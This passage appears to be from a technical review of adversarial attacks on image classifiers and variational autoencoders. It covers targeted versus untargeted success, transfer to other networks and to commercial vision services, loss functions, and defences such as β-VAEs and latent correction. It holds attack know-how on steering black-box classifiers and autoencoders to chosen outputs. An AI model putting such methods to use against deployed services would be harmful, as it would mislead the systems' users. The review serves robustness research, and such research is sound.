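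The same holds for photographs in a thousand classes. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) attacked 100 ImageNet photographs on five classifiers (three sizes of ResNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet). For each photograph, they picked a target label far in meaning from the true one. With full access to the network and 100 optimisation steps, they got the chosen label for all 100 photographs on all five classifiers. Their perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 on the 0 to 255 scale, which an L∞ budget of 16 would not allow.

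When the attacker has the weights of an undefended classifier, a many-step attack usually hits the target, though it needs a larger perturbation than it would to cause an arbitrary error. Low targeted success is therefore not a general rule, and needs an explanation when a paper reports it.

### What a single step can reach

The next table shows results from several of Liu and colleagues' experiments on the same photographs. Each entry is the share of photographs on which the attack met its goal, as a range across the five classifiers. The one-step attack is the L2 version of FGSM. The perturbations in the first four rows are about the same size, and those in the last row are about a third larger.

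| Attack | On the network used to compute it | On other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, one step | 95–99% | 75–93% |
| Untargeted, many steps | 100% | 61–95% |
| Targeted, one step | 1% | 0–2% |
| Targeted, many steps | 100% | 0–4% |
| Targeted, many steps, computed on four networks at once | 63–99% | 11–46% |

With one gradient step, an attacker can make a network misclassify almost every photograph, but he gets the label he wants for only one in a hundred. He attacks the same network whose gradient he used, so poor transfer between networks can't explain the low rate. For most photographs, a larger step did not help.

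Liu and colleagues argue that a specific wrong answer is harder to produce because a one-step attack can only choose how far to move along a single straight line, and that line passes through few classes. They took one photograph of an anemone fish and mapped the labels that classifiers gave on a plane through it, spanned by one network's gradient and a random direction. Each classifier gave between 9 and 21 different labels on the plane. The other 98% or so of ImageNet's labels did not occur there, so moving within it could not produce them.

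The plane is only partial evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. It comes from one photograph, and a targeted attack uses a different gradient for each label, so its line should at least start towards the chosen class. Another of their observations helps explain why it doesn't reach that class. When they moved along the gradient line in the direction that should strengthen the correct label, the classifiers lost that label too, and sooner than along a random direction. Over that distance, the gradient at the clean image no longer describes the loss. This doesn't hurt an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any error, but a targeted attack needs the line to stay accurate all the way to one region and has no later step in which to correct its direction.

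A low success rate for targeted FGSM is therefore poor evidence of whether an attacker can steer the network, and targeted FGSM is a very weak baseline for new attacks.

### Moving to another network

In Liu and colleagues' tests, many-step targeted attacks always hit the target on the network used to compute them but almost never did on another network. The untargeted versions fooled the other networks on 61% to 95% of the photographs. When the researchers raised the root-mean-square change from about 23 to about 31, still no targeted attack succeeded on another network more than 5% of the time, so the size of the change was not the obstacle.

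One possible reason is the shape of the regions that each classifier assigns to each label. Around the anemone fish image, the boundary of the correct region was nearly the same for all five classifiers, so a perturbation that leaves the correct region of one network tends to leave it in the others as well. Far outside that boundary, the classifiers gave different labels, so a perturbation that makes one network answer "ostrich" may produce almost any label on another. The gradients of different networks were also nearly at right angles. The cosine of the angle between them averaged at most 0.04, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction.

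Different networks share some wrong answers. Among untargeted examples computed on VGG-16 that fooled both networks of a pair, the two gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, depending on the pair. Even 13% is far above chance, since there are 999 wrong labels. "Jigsaw puzzle" was the most common wrong label on four of the five networks. But the shared labels tend to be ones the attack reaches without aiming for them, so an attacker who wants a specific label, such as "ostrich", can't count on it carrying over to another network.

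One remedy is to attack several networks at once. Liu and colleagues averaged the output probabilities of four classifiers, searched for an image that this average assigned to the target label, and tested that image on a fifth classifier. The fifth classifier gave the target label for 11% to 46% of the photographs. These perturbations were larger, but single-network perturbations of the same size had failed, so the gain must come mostly from using several networks.

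The high end of that range, however, overstates how well the attack works on an unrelated network. The three rates from 38% to 46% are for ResNets, and in each case the four networks under attack included the other two ResNets. The rates were lower for VGG-16 (24%) and GoogLeNet (11%), which had no close relatives in the group. One-step targeted attacks stayed at about 1% even with four networks.

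On commercial services, where the attacker knows neither the weights nor the training data, the same images can be used to measure how often an attack produces any wrong label and how often it produces the chosen one. Liu and colleagues sent their targeted examples to Clarifai, an image-labelling company. Of those computed on four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the true content, but only 18% received labels close to the target. For examples computed on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. Liu and colleagues judged closeness by eye because Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's.

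*On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) reports a similar test on Google Cloud Vision with 100 images. The best attack removed the true label from the service's answer 51% of the time and inserted the target label 18% of the time. A targeted attack counted as a success if the target appeared anywhere in the service's list of up to ten labels, whereas an untargeted attack succeeded only if the true label was absent from the whole list. These rules favour the targeted attack, so comparing only the top labels might well show a wider gap.

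### Stopping too early

Zhao and colleagues also argue that earlier researchers made targeted transfer look harder than it is because most stopped their attacks after 20 steps or fewer, following the practice in untargeted work. Untargeted attacks reach their best transfer rate quickly, but targeted ones keep improving for hundreds of steps.

To show this, they ran the basic iterative method on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with a budget of 16 out of 255. They added three techniques to help the attack transfer to other networks: momentum, smoothing the gradient to imitate small shifts of the image, and randomly resizing and padding the image before each gradient computation. They compared cross-entropy with a simpler loss, the negative of the target's logit, which they call the logit loss. The table gives the share of images attacked using ResNet-50 that another network classified as the target.

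| Attacked network and loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| DenseNet-121, logit loss | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
| VGG-16, logit loss | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| Inception v3, cross-entropy | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Inception v3, logit loss | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |

On DenseNet-121, the two losses look almost equally good after 20 steps but are 30 percentage points apart after 300. A short test can even reverse a ranking. When Zhao and colleagues computed attacks on several similar networks at once, an earlier loss called Po+Trip beat cross-entropy after 20 steps, by 56.8% to 51.6% on average, but trailed it after 100 steps, by 84.4% to 87.7%.

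Of the three aids, only random resizing produced substantial targeted transfer on its own. It changes the image's size and position at every step, so the perturbation can't depend on the fine details of how one network responds to one exact arrangement of pixels. More steps are not enough by themselves. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports that without any such aid, the plain iterative attack with the logit loss never exceeded 0.2% targeted success from ResNet-50 to Inception v3, whether it ran for 10 steps or 400. Inception v3 is unusually hard to transfer to, however, as the table above also shows.

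The choice of surrogate matters as much as how the attacker uses it. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, targeted attacks made with 300 steps of the logit loss succeeded against DenseNet-121 13.2% of the time when the surrogate was VGG-16, compared with 72.5% when it was ResNet-50. They suggest this may be because ResNet and DenseNet both have connections that skip over layers.

### Losses that guide the search badly

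An attack can also fail on the attacker's own network because the gradient of its loss doesn't lead to the target. Carlini and Wagner tested this on MNIST with two versions of a loss that measures how far the target is behind the strongest other class, one using probabilities and the other using logits. The attack always succeeded with logits, but with probabilities it succeeded for 80% of images when the target was the easiest wrong digit, 44% when it was random and 18% when it was the hardest.

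A chosen wrong answer is harder to produce because of softmax. When a classifier is very sure of its answer, the target's probability is close to 0 and stays there under any small change to the pixels. A loss built on probabilities is then almost flat around the clean image, which leaves too small a gradient to guide the search. The loss is flatter for targets further from the classifier's answer, which is why the hardest digits were affected most.

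People have mistaken this kind of failure for a defence. In defensive distillation, a network learns from the softened probabilities of another network, which has the side effect of making its logits very large. Existing attacks succeeded 95% of the time on ordinary networks but only 0.5% on distilled ones. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, shrank the logits before they entered the softmax and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. The modified attack produced the chosen digit for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The distilled network was as easy to attack as an ordinary one, and the old attacks had failed because of how their calculations handled the large logits.

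Cross-entropy does not have this problem at the start. Its gradient with respect to the target's logit is −1 + p_t, where p_t is the target's probability, so the gradient is strong while the target is improbable. It weakens as the attack succeeds, and at a probability of 99% it is only −0.01. This hardly matters when attacking the attacker's own network, since the image already has the target label by then. A transfer attack needs to continue, because an image that the surrogate only just classifies as an ostrich may get a different label from another network.

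The logit loss has a gradient of −1 with respect to the target's logit, however probable the target becomes. Zhao and colleagues credit this constant gradient for the loss's better transfer. Po+Trip makes the gradient grow as the image approaches the target, by measuring the distance between them in a curved space, and adds a term that pushes the image away from its original class. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Po+Trip beat cross-entropy when the surrogate was ResNet-50 but usually did worse when the surrogate was DenseNet-121. They suspect that the growing gradient makes the attack overshoot.

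These explanations are incomplete, because the attacks in question step along the sign of the gradient. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

(1 − p_t) · (Σ qᵢ∇Zᵢ − ∇Z_t),

where the sum covers all classes except the target, and qᵢ is class i's share of the probability that the target has not yet taken. As p_t approaches 1, the factor in front shrinks every entry of the gradient by the same proportion. Taking the sign removes it, unless the numbers become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. The momentum formula removes it as well, because it rescales each gradient before adding it to the total. The same reasoning makes overshooting an odd explanation for Po+Trip's failures.

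Taking the sign of the gradient does not remove the difference in direction between cross-entropy and the logit loss. Cross-entropy uses part of every step to push down the target's strongest rivals, while the logit loss only pushes the target up. A result from Zhao and colleagues suggests that this difference matters. They also tested Carlini and Wagner's logit-difference loss, which has no fading factor but does push down the top rival, and it transferred much worse than the logit loss at every setting they tried. They suggest that suppressing other classes interferes with raising the target.

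Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, put the emphasis elsewhere. They tracked the margin, the gap between the target's logit and those of its rivals, during attacks on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy and with Po+Trip, the margin rose quickly and then stopped growing. With the logit loss it kept growing, and so did the transfer rate. They therefore tried to repair cross-entropy by "calibrating" the logits, in three ways:

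- Divide every logit by a constant T, called the temperature. If the margin normally stalls at 10, it should now stall at about 10 times T.
- Divide every logit by the current gap between the two highest ones. The target's probability can then never exceed 73%, so the pull never fades, and there is no constant to tune.
- Drop cross-entropy and minimise the angle between the image's features in the last layer and the target class's weights.

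With a temperature of 20, the logits behaved much as they do under the logit loss. The formula above suggests that this is because dividing by a large T makes the probabilities more even. The shares qᵢ then spread over hundreds of classes instead of concentrating on the top rivals, so the loss mostly pushes up the target logit. If so, the calibrated loss works because it becomes close to the logit loss.

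A later comparison in *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) fits that reading. It tested both losses on four surrogate models. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average targeted transfer rate was 39.9% for calibrated logits and 38.6% for the plain logit loss. With VGG-16, the plain logit loss did better, at 7.7% compared with 6.8%. Both losses are far better than plain cross-entropy, and the choice between them makes little difference.

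With the logit loss, a universal perturbation can sometimes force a chosen label. Zhao and colleagues started from a uniform grey image, ran 300 steps towards one target class, and added the resulting perturbation to all 1,000 of their test images. They repeated this for every ImageNet class. On average, the images received the target label 65.9% of the time with VGG-16, about 22% with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and 4.7% with Inception v3. With cross-entropy, the rates were 20.1% for VGG-16 and less than 10% for the others. An attacker can therefore have some control over the label without seeing the input or collecting any data. On most networks, though, the success rate is much lower than the 78% to 94% that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported for changing the label to any wrong one, even though they used a smaller limit on perturbation size.

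### Near and distant targets

Based on the linear example, a target's starting position should matter, and Zhao and colleagues tested this for transfer attacks. They ranked the classes by their scores on the clean image and chose targets at different ranks.

| Target's place in the list | Cross-entropy | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd (the easiest wrong class) | 89.9% | 83.8% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 81.3% |
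| 200th | 49.7% | 75.0% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 71.0% |
| 1000th (the least likely class) | 25.1% | 52.8% |

When the target is the runner-up, the class the model ranks second, the attack is nearly untargeted and cross-entropy does best. That makes sense if pushing down the leading class, as cross-entropy tends to do, helps when the target is next in line. Its success rate falls by more than two thirds as the target moves from second place to last. A paper whose attack can target the runner-up would rank the losses in the wrong order for any attacker who wants a particular class, and it would report a targeted success rate close to an untargeted one.

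### Different networks use different parts of the image

Zeng and colleagues give a more concrete explanation of why targeted attacks do not transfer between networks. They mapped which parts of an image contribute most to a given label's score. Different networks tend to rely on the same parts for the true label, which helps untargeted attacks, but they often rely on different parts for the target label. In one example, an attack on VGG-16 added evidence for "marmoset" in the lower part of a flower crown, while ResNet-50's score for "marmoset" depended on an area at the lower right. The attack failed on ResNet-50 and two other networks.

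The "everywhere" attack is meant to place evidence for the target label in many parts of the image at once. At each step, it cuts the image into a 4 × 4 grid, picks nine of the 16 blocks at random, and makes nine extra images, each showing one block on a plain background. It then adjusts the image to move all nine and the full image towards the target label. If the attack works, each block contains enough evidence for the target by itself, so it matters less which parts of the image the attacked network relies on.

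With the logit loss, the everywhere attack raised the average targeted transfer rate from 38.6% to 49.7% when ResNet-50 was the surrogate, and from 2.1% to 8.4% when it was Inception v3. The maps also changed as expected. With cross-entropy and VGG-16 as the surrogate, the surrogate's important regions covered 50–65% of the attacked network's, up from 25–38%. These results support the explanation but don't settle it. Zeng and colleagues gave both attacks 200 steps, but each step of the everywhere attack processes ten images instead of one. Some of the gain may come from the extra computation or the greater variety of inputs.

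*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) starts with a finished targeted example, continues to adjust it, and averages the versions along the way. For transfer from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, this raised cross-entropy's success rate from 11.3% to 50.3%, while the everywhere attack raised it to 50.6%. The two methods worked about equally well but share no obvious mechanism, so unequal regions are unlikely to be the only thing that limits targeted transfer.

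Even the most successful attack in Zeng and colleagues' comparison depended heavily on which surrogate the attacker had. It combined the everywhere attack with a method that mixes in features of other images during the search. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it hit the target 69.8% of the time on average, and 54.2% of the time on Swin, a transformer built quite differently from the other networks in the test. With VGG-16 or Inception v3 as the surrogate, it averaged 26% to 27%.

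*BlackboxBench* (2023), a large comparison of attacks that work without the attacked network's weights, was more critical of most existing methods. It found that they couldn't transfer a chosen label even with extra steps, a logit loss and a larger budget, although they did well as untargeted attacks. The exceptions were methods that adjust the surrogate, which greatly narrowed the gap. One such adjustment is to train the surrogate to resist small perturbations. Targeted examples computed on a slightly robust surrogate have transferred to transformers and even to CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. A likely reason is that faint patterns that only one network responds to can't fool a robust surrogate, so the perturbation has to resemble the target. Zhao and colleagues saw a hint of this when they removed the budget altogether and the perturbations began to look like the target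 class.

### More precise targets

All of these targets are labels, and a label is an imprecise target because many different images count as an ostrich. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), a paper on speech recognition, proposes that transfer gets harder as the target becomes more precise. An attack on a ten-class image classifier has to produce one particular answer out of ten, while an attack that makes a speech recogniser transcribe a chosen five-word English sentence has to produce one out of roughly 10²⁶.

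If that is right, an attack that must make an autoencoder produce one particular picture should transfer very badly. But the hypothesis concerns only transfer, so the success rate could still be high when the attacker can compute gradients through the network he is attacking, as most attacks on reconstructions assume.

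## Can an attacker choose what an autoencoder reconstructs?

An attacker who has an autoencoder's weights can often make it reconstruct a picture of one digit or face as another of his choice. He usually has to change the input visibly, and his success depends on which part of the autoencoder his loss measures. Kos and colleagues ran the founding experiment, attacking VAEs and VAE-GANs trained on MNIST digits, SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces).

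### Three attacks on one autoencoder

In one attack scenario, a sender and a receiver exchange latent vectors. The attacker has a copy of the VAE but cannot alter what the two transmit. He can only show the sender a picture, for instance on a web page, and hope that the sender passes it on. The sender and receiver can also be the same person, who compresses a picture to disk and later sees a different one when opening the file.

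The attacker is well placed to use a gradient attack because he supplies the clean image himself and doesn't have to guess the input. He also needs an example of what he wants the receiver to see, but one picture can be enough.

Let E be the encoder and D the decoder. The attacker wants the smallest change to x for which a reliable judge would assign the reconstruction D(E(x*)) to his target class. He cannot compute gradients through a human judge, so Kos and colleagues put a loss in the judge's place and minimise

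λ · ‖x* − x‖₂ + loss(x*),

much as Carlini and Wagner do for classifiers. The constant λ sets how heavily the size of the perturbation counts. They take 1,000 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel, and compare three losses:

- For the classifier attack, they train a small classifier C to read digits from the latent vector, without changing the VAE. The loss is the cross-entropy of C(E(x*)) for the target class.
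- For the VAE-loss attack, they pick a target image x_t and reuse the loss that trained the VAE. The reconstruction error now compares D(E(x*)) with D(E(x_t)), the target's own reconstruction.
- For the latent attack, they compare only latent vectors, and the loss is ‖E(x*) − E(x_t)‖₂.

The latent attack works because the decoder receives only the latent vector. If x* has the same latent vector as the target, the decoder outputs the same picture for both. The attack is also faster than the VAE-loss attack because it doesn't have to run the decoder at every step. Making 1,000 adversarial MNIST images took 236 seconds with the latent attack and 734 seconds with the VAE-loss attack.

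These experiments use the mean of the encoder's distribution as the latent vector. When Kos and colleagues drew random samples instead, the reconstructions changed little and the attack generally still worked.

### Fooling a classifier without changing the picture

To score thousands of attacks, Kos and colleagues need an automatic judge. Their classifier C reads latent vectors, not pictures, so they send each reconstruction through the encoder a second time and take the label

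ŷ = C(E(D(E(x*)))).

From these labels they compute the untargeted success rate, which they write AS_ignore-target, and the targeted rate, AS_target.

Without the second pass, the classifier attack on MNIST looks almost perfect. For eight of the ten target digits, C gave every adversarial example the target label, and for the other two, at least 95% of the wrong labels matched the target. With the second pass, AS_target for the target digit 4 was 0% from every source digit, and most of those reconstructions looked like a 5. The attack had found latent vectors that C labels "4" but that the decoder does not turn into a 4. Kos and colleagues suggest that C sometimes gives confident wrong labels to latent vectors far from those of the training images, where the decoder also fails to produce a plausible image.

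The table shows their MNIST results for four target digits, averaged over the nine possible source digits with equal weight. Each cell lists the untargeted rate, then the targeted rate.

| Target digit | Classifier attack | Latent attack, one target image | Latent attack, mean of the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% / 75% | 100% / 100% | 99% / 99% |
| 3 | 33% / 14% | 89% / 19% | 90% / 84% |
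| 4 | 76% / 0% | 97% / 91% | 85% / 81% |
| 8 | 22% / 4% | 89% / 0% | 74% / 66% |

The latent attack is clearly better than the classifier attack, but it never produced an 8 when the target was one randomly chosen 8. Every image that started as a digit from 1 to 7, or as a 9, changed its label, while no image that started as a 0 did. The simplest explanation is that C classified all the outputs as zeros, probably because it also classifies the reconstruction of that particular 8 as a zero. If so, the attack may have reproduced its target faithfully, and the target was a bad example of an 8.

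Using the average latent vector of all the training 8s instead raised the targeted rate to between 12% and 100%, depending on the source digit. Averaging can also lower the rate, which for the digit 9 was about 95% with a single image and 55% with the mean. An attacker who needs only one convincing picture can try several targets and keep the best result.

The appendix these numbers come from prints one set of results twice. The results of the single-image latent attack appear again, identical to two decimal places, under a caption for the VAE-loss attack with an average target. According to the text, the match is expected because the target image is the same, but the two captions describe different targets. Two different losses are also very unlikely to produce identical results for all 90 pairs of digits, especially since the average perturbation had an L2 size of 2.96 for one attack and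 3.68 for the other.

The automatic judge can also be wrong, because it depends on the encoder correctly encoding the decoder's pictures. *Robust VAEs via Generating Process of Noise Augmented Data* (2024) cites earlier work suggesting that VAEs do not consistently encode typical samples from their own decoder. One of the MNIST results may be an example. When the attack aimed to make 5s reconstruct as 4s, C labelled 97% of the reconstructions "5", but Kos and colleagues describe the same pictures as looking like a 0 or a 3.

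### House numbers and faces

The VAE-loss attack did about as well as the latent attack on MNIST but much worse on SVHN. Kos and colleagues looked at 100 SVHN reconstructions from each attack, with a zero as the target. About 85 from the latent attack were convincing zeros, while only about 5 from the VAE-loss attack could pass for zeros. The latent attack also made larger changes to the input, with an average L2 size of 2.80 compared with 2.36, but a difference of about a fifth can hardly explain the gap. They could not find a setting of λ that made the classifier attack work on SVHN.

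Some of the successes are less impressive given what the inputs looked like. In a sample of 12 house numbers, the autoencoder reconstructed 11 as zeros. But two of the adversarial inputs already looked like zeros, so a zero was the correct reconstruction. Two more looked like a zero or another digit, depending on whether the viewer focused on the light or the dark areas.

The order of the attacks reversed on CelebA. Both attacks made most reconstructions resemble the chosen face, but the VAE loss gave a better likeness with a slightly smaller perturbation. Faces have no natural classes, so this comparison is a judgement by eye. The results still show that an attack through the decoder can work on colour photographs, and that none of these losses is best for every autoencoder.

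The latent attack's root-mean-square change was 0.105 on MNIST, 0.051 on SVHN and 0.088 on CelebA, or about 27, 13 and 22 on a scale from 0 to 255. These perturbations were not tiny, and an L∞ budget of 16 on that scale would rule out the ones on MNIST and CelebA.

### One gradient-sign step

Kos and colleagues also tried FGSM, but concentrated on the 1,000-step optimisation because it worked much better. They show only untargeted FGSM results. With the VAE loss, FGSM changed the digit in none of 100 VAE reconstructions and in two of 100 VAE-GAN reconstructions, where a 6 became a 0 and a 9 became a 4.

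These numbers come from untargeted attacks, and a targeted step would follow a different gradient, but they show how much an autoencoder changes the problem. In Liu and colleagues' tests on photographs, a single untargeted step made a classifier wrong at least 95% of the time. Here a similar step rarely produced a wrong digit, so there is little reason to expect a single step to produce a chosen one.

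### Reproducing a whole picture

A reconstruction that passes for some zero is an easier goal than one that matches a particular image. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, set themselves the harder goal at about the same time as Kos and colleagues. They first tried to bring the output directly towards the target image, but this only blurred it. They then attacked the latent layer by minimising

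KL(z_a, z_t) + C · ‖d‖,

where d is the perturbation, C is a constant, and z_a and z_t are the distributions that the encoder outputs for the adversarial image and the target. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. If two bell curves have the same spread σ and means μ_a and μ_t, it equals (μ_a − μ_t)²/(2σ²). A gap between the means therefore costs more where the encoder is more precise.

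They ran the attack on 25 pairs of original and target images from each of MNIST and SVHN, using 100 values of C for each pair. Perturbations as small as those that fool classifiers left the reconstructions almost unchanged. As the perturbation grew, the reconstruction moved towards the target roughly in proportion, until the latent representation essentially matched the target's. For some pairs, they found a perturbation that kept the input similar to the original but made the output resemble the target. Ordinary autoencoders behaved like VAEs and were only slightly easier to attack.

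For comparison, Tabacof and colleagues attacked classifiers on the same datasets. The probability of the target class jumped suddenly, but its logit rose in proportion to the perturbation, just as the change in the reconstructions had. Softmax creates the jump. Suppose a classifier has two classes and an attack moves the target's logit steadily from 4 below the other to 4 above it. The target's probability rises from 2% to 98%, and most of that rise, from 12% to 88%, happens in the middle half of the path. A classifier also gives a different answer as soon as it crosses a threshold, whereas an attacker who wants a particular picture has to move the reconstruction all the way to it.

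Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, measure this trade-off with a score. They plot the distance from the output to the target against the size of the perturbation, scale both axes to run from 0 to 1, and take the area under the curve. A higher score means a more resistant autoencoder. At 1 on the horizontal axis, the perturbation is as large as the difference between the original and the target, so the attacker could submit the target itself. If the distance falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 and reaches 0 halfway along the horizontal axis, the score is 0.25, or 25 when multiplied by 100 as in the next table.

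The tests covered a plain VAE, a convolutional VAE and DRAW. DRAW is a recurrent VAE that builds an image in several steps and can use attention to focus on one part at a time. The scores are averages over the MNIST, SVHN and CelebA datasets.

| Autoencoder | Attack on the latent layer | Attack on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
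| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 1 step, with attention | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, with attention | 95 | 47 |

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that both the repeated steps and the attention mechanism make DRAW more resistant, but the evidence for the repeated steps is weak. Without attention, going from 1 step to 16 raised the score from 19 to 75 against the latent attack but made no real difference against the output attack. An attacker can therefore choose the output attack, which works about as well on this 16-step version as on a plain VAE. Attention seems to help, since DRAW with attention and 16 steps was the hardest to fool with either attack.

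No attack on any of these models reproduced the target image well without immediately visible changes to the input. Much of the apparent disagreement with Kos and colleagues, whose perturbations were also visible, comes from how each group measures success. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the earlier success rates only require the reconstruction to have the right class, whereas their own measure depends on how the whole image looks.

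### Why a chosen latent vector costs more

Later papers use different names for the same two goals. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (Kuzina, 2021) calls an attack "supervised" if it aims for a specific latent code and "unsupervised" if any very different code will do. Most later work studies unsupervised, or untargeted, attacks. *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2022) lists six types of attack on VAEs, only two of which have a target. It lists PGD as an untargeted attack that researchers have used only while training a VAE.

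The linear approximation behind FGSM also shows how these goals differ. A small perturbation δ moves the latent vector by about Jδ, where J is the encoder's Jacobian, the table of how fast each latent number changes with each pixel. The squared length of Jδ is δᵀJᵀJδ, so an untargeted attacker with an L2 budget should follow the direction that JᵀJ stretches the most. *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry* (Khan, 2022) develops this idea with a version of JᵀJ that accounts for the VAE's randomness, and proposes robustness scores based on how unevenly this matrix stretches different directions.

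A targeted attacker can't choose the most sensitive direction, because Jδ has to equal the difference between the target's latent vector and the original's. Suppose a pixel perturbation of size 1 can move the latent vector by 10 in one direction but only by 0.5 in another. Moving the latent vector by 1 then takes a perturbation of size 0.1 in the first direction and 2 in the second. An attacker who only wants to damage the reconstruction can use the first direction, but one whose target differs from the original in the second needs a perturbation 20 times as large for the same latent change.

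The approximation holds only for small changes, and turning a 5 into a 0 is too large a change. It still suggests why random noise has so little effect and why some pairs of digits are much easier to attack than others.

### Smoother autoencoders

Small input changes can alter a reconstruction only if the encoder or the decoder amplifies them. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (Willetts, Camuto and colleagues, 2019) explains how training can allow this. If an autoencoder has almost no randomness in its latent vectors, it can behave like a lookup table, because nothing forces similar images to have similar latent vectors as long as it reconstructs its training images correctly. Neighbouring latent vectors may then decode to different faces, with unused gaps between them that an attacker can exploit. Adding noise to the latent vector during training discourages this, because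 the decoder has to produce nearly the same picture from any nearby point.

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, turn the argument into a bound. They call a VAE r-robust to a perturbation if its reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within a distance r of the normal one. For small perturbations, this holds for any perturbation with an L2 size of up to at least

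R = σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖,

where σ_min is the smallest spread in the encoder's output, ‖J‖ measures the overall size of its Jacobian, and p is the probability that the reconstruction stays within r when nobody attacks. Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations: it is 0 at a probability of 50% and about 1.28 at 90%.

If σ_min is 0.1, p is 90% and ‖J‖ is 2, then R is 0.064. Doubling the spread doubles R only if p stays the same. If the extra noise lowers p to 70%, R falls to 0.052, and if it lowers p to 50%, no protection remains. The bound also applies to targeted attacks, since an attacker cannot reliably reach a picture more than r away from the normal reconstruction. It does not cover larger perturbations, however, and successful targeted attacks tend to use large ones.

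One way to get a noisier and less sensitive encoder is to train a β-VAE, which multiplies the penalty on unusual latent distributions by a constant β. Camuto and colleagues confirm that raising β increases the spread, shrinks the Jacobian and makes attacks less damaging. But a higher β also worsens the reconstructions, and if it is too large, the VAE fails to reconstruct even clean images. Khan reports an alternative that avoids this loss of quality, which uses mixup (training on blends of images) to fill the empty regions of the latent space.

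Willetts and colleagues penalise only the statistical dependence between the latent numbers, which reduces quality less than raising β does. They tested this penalty with targeted latent attacks. In one, they tried to make a photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman come out as the magazine editor Anna Wintour. An ordinary VAE produced a face much like Wintour's. With the penalty, the output resembled neither person, so the attack missed its target but still prevented a faithful reconstruction. A VAE with several layers of latent vectors and the same penalty still produced a recognisable Jackman.

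The resistant version feeds every layer of latent vectors to the decoder. When the decoder used only the lowest layer, the penalty did not give the same protection, perhaps because the attacker then had to control only that layer.

### Correcting the latent vector

Kuzina and colleagues leave the VAE unchanged and try to repair the latent vector after the attack. They reason that the adversarial image still looks like the original. If the encoder gives a picture of a 5 the latent vector of a 0, that vector fits the picture poorly, because the decoder would draw a 0 from it. The defender can then search for a latent vector that fits the picture better.

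The defender starts from the encoder's answer z and draws new latent vectors according to

p(z | x*) ∝ p(x* | z) · p(z).

The first factor on the right is large when z decodes to something like the image received, and the second is large when z is a common kind of latent vector. The sampling method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), uses gradients to move towards regions where the product is high. Kuzina and colleagues prove a bound on how far the corrected distribution can be from the one the encoder gives for the clean image. Part of the gap shrinks as the sampler runs longer, part comes from the encoder's inaccuracy, and the rest disappears as the perturbation becomes small. Again, the guarantee is weakest for large perturbations, and it stops being useful once the adversarial input actually looks like the target.

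Their attacker knows the encoder but not the correction step. An attacker who also knows the correction step can compute gradients with the correction in place. Later experiments tested this with untargeted attacks.

### Gradients that fade on the way back

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness if its gradients were poor. Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* that poor gradients have made autoencoders look safer than they are. An attack on the output has to backpropagate the gradient through every layer of the decoder and the encoder. Many layers are ill-conditioned, which means they stretch some directions far more than others. If three successive layers each shrink a direction to a hundredth of its size, only a millionth of that part of the gradient reaches the pixels.

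The usual untargeted attacks maximise either the change in the output or the change in the latent vector, and project the perturbation back into the budget after each step as PGD does. Ramanaik and colleagues combine the two and add the other layers. Their method, GRILL, maximises

δ_out · (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ₋₁),

where δ_out is the distance between the adversarial and clean outputs, and δₖ is the distance between the activations after layer k. An early layer can provide a usable gradient even if the signal from the output has faded. The attack starts from small random noise. At the clean image all these distances are zero, and the gradient of the product is zero too, so an FGSM step from there would have no direction to follow.

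They tested single perturbations designed to work on many images. On NVAE, a deep VAE with many ill-conditioned layers, GRILL distorted the output 38% to 57% more than the baselines. On DiffAE, whose decoder is a diffusion model, the gain over the strongest baseline was 14% to 16%. On three autoencoders with milder conditioning, GRILL roughly matched or slightly outperformed the best existing attack. This pattern fits the explanation, but the baselines for NVAE and DiffAE included only latent attacks, because running those decoders at every step took too much computation.

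Ramanaik and colleagues also don't fully explain why the product helps. If the gradient of δ_out vanished, multiplying by δ_out would only rescale the gradient of the sum. Adam largely ignores gradient scale, so GRILL should then do about as well as the plain sum of the layer distances. In their tests it did clearly better, so the gradient of δ_out was probably weak but still useful.

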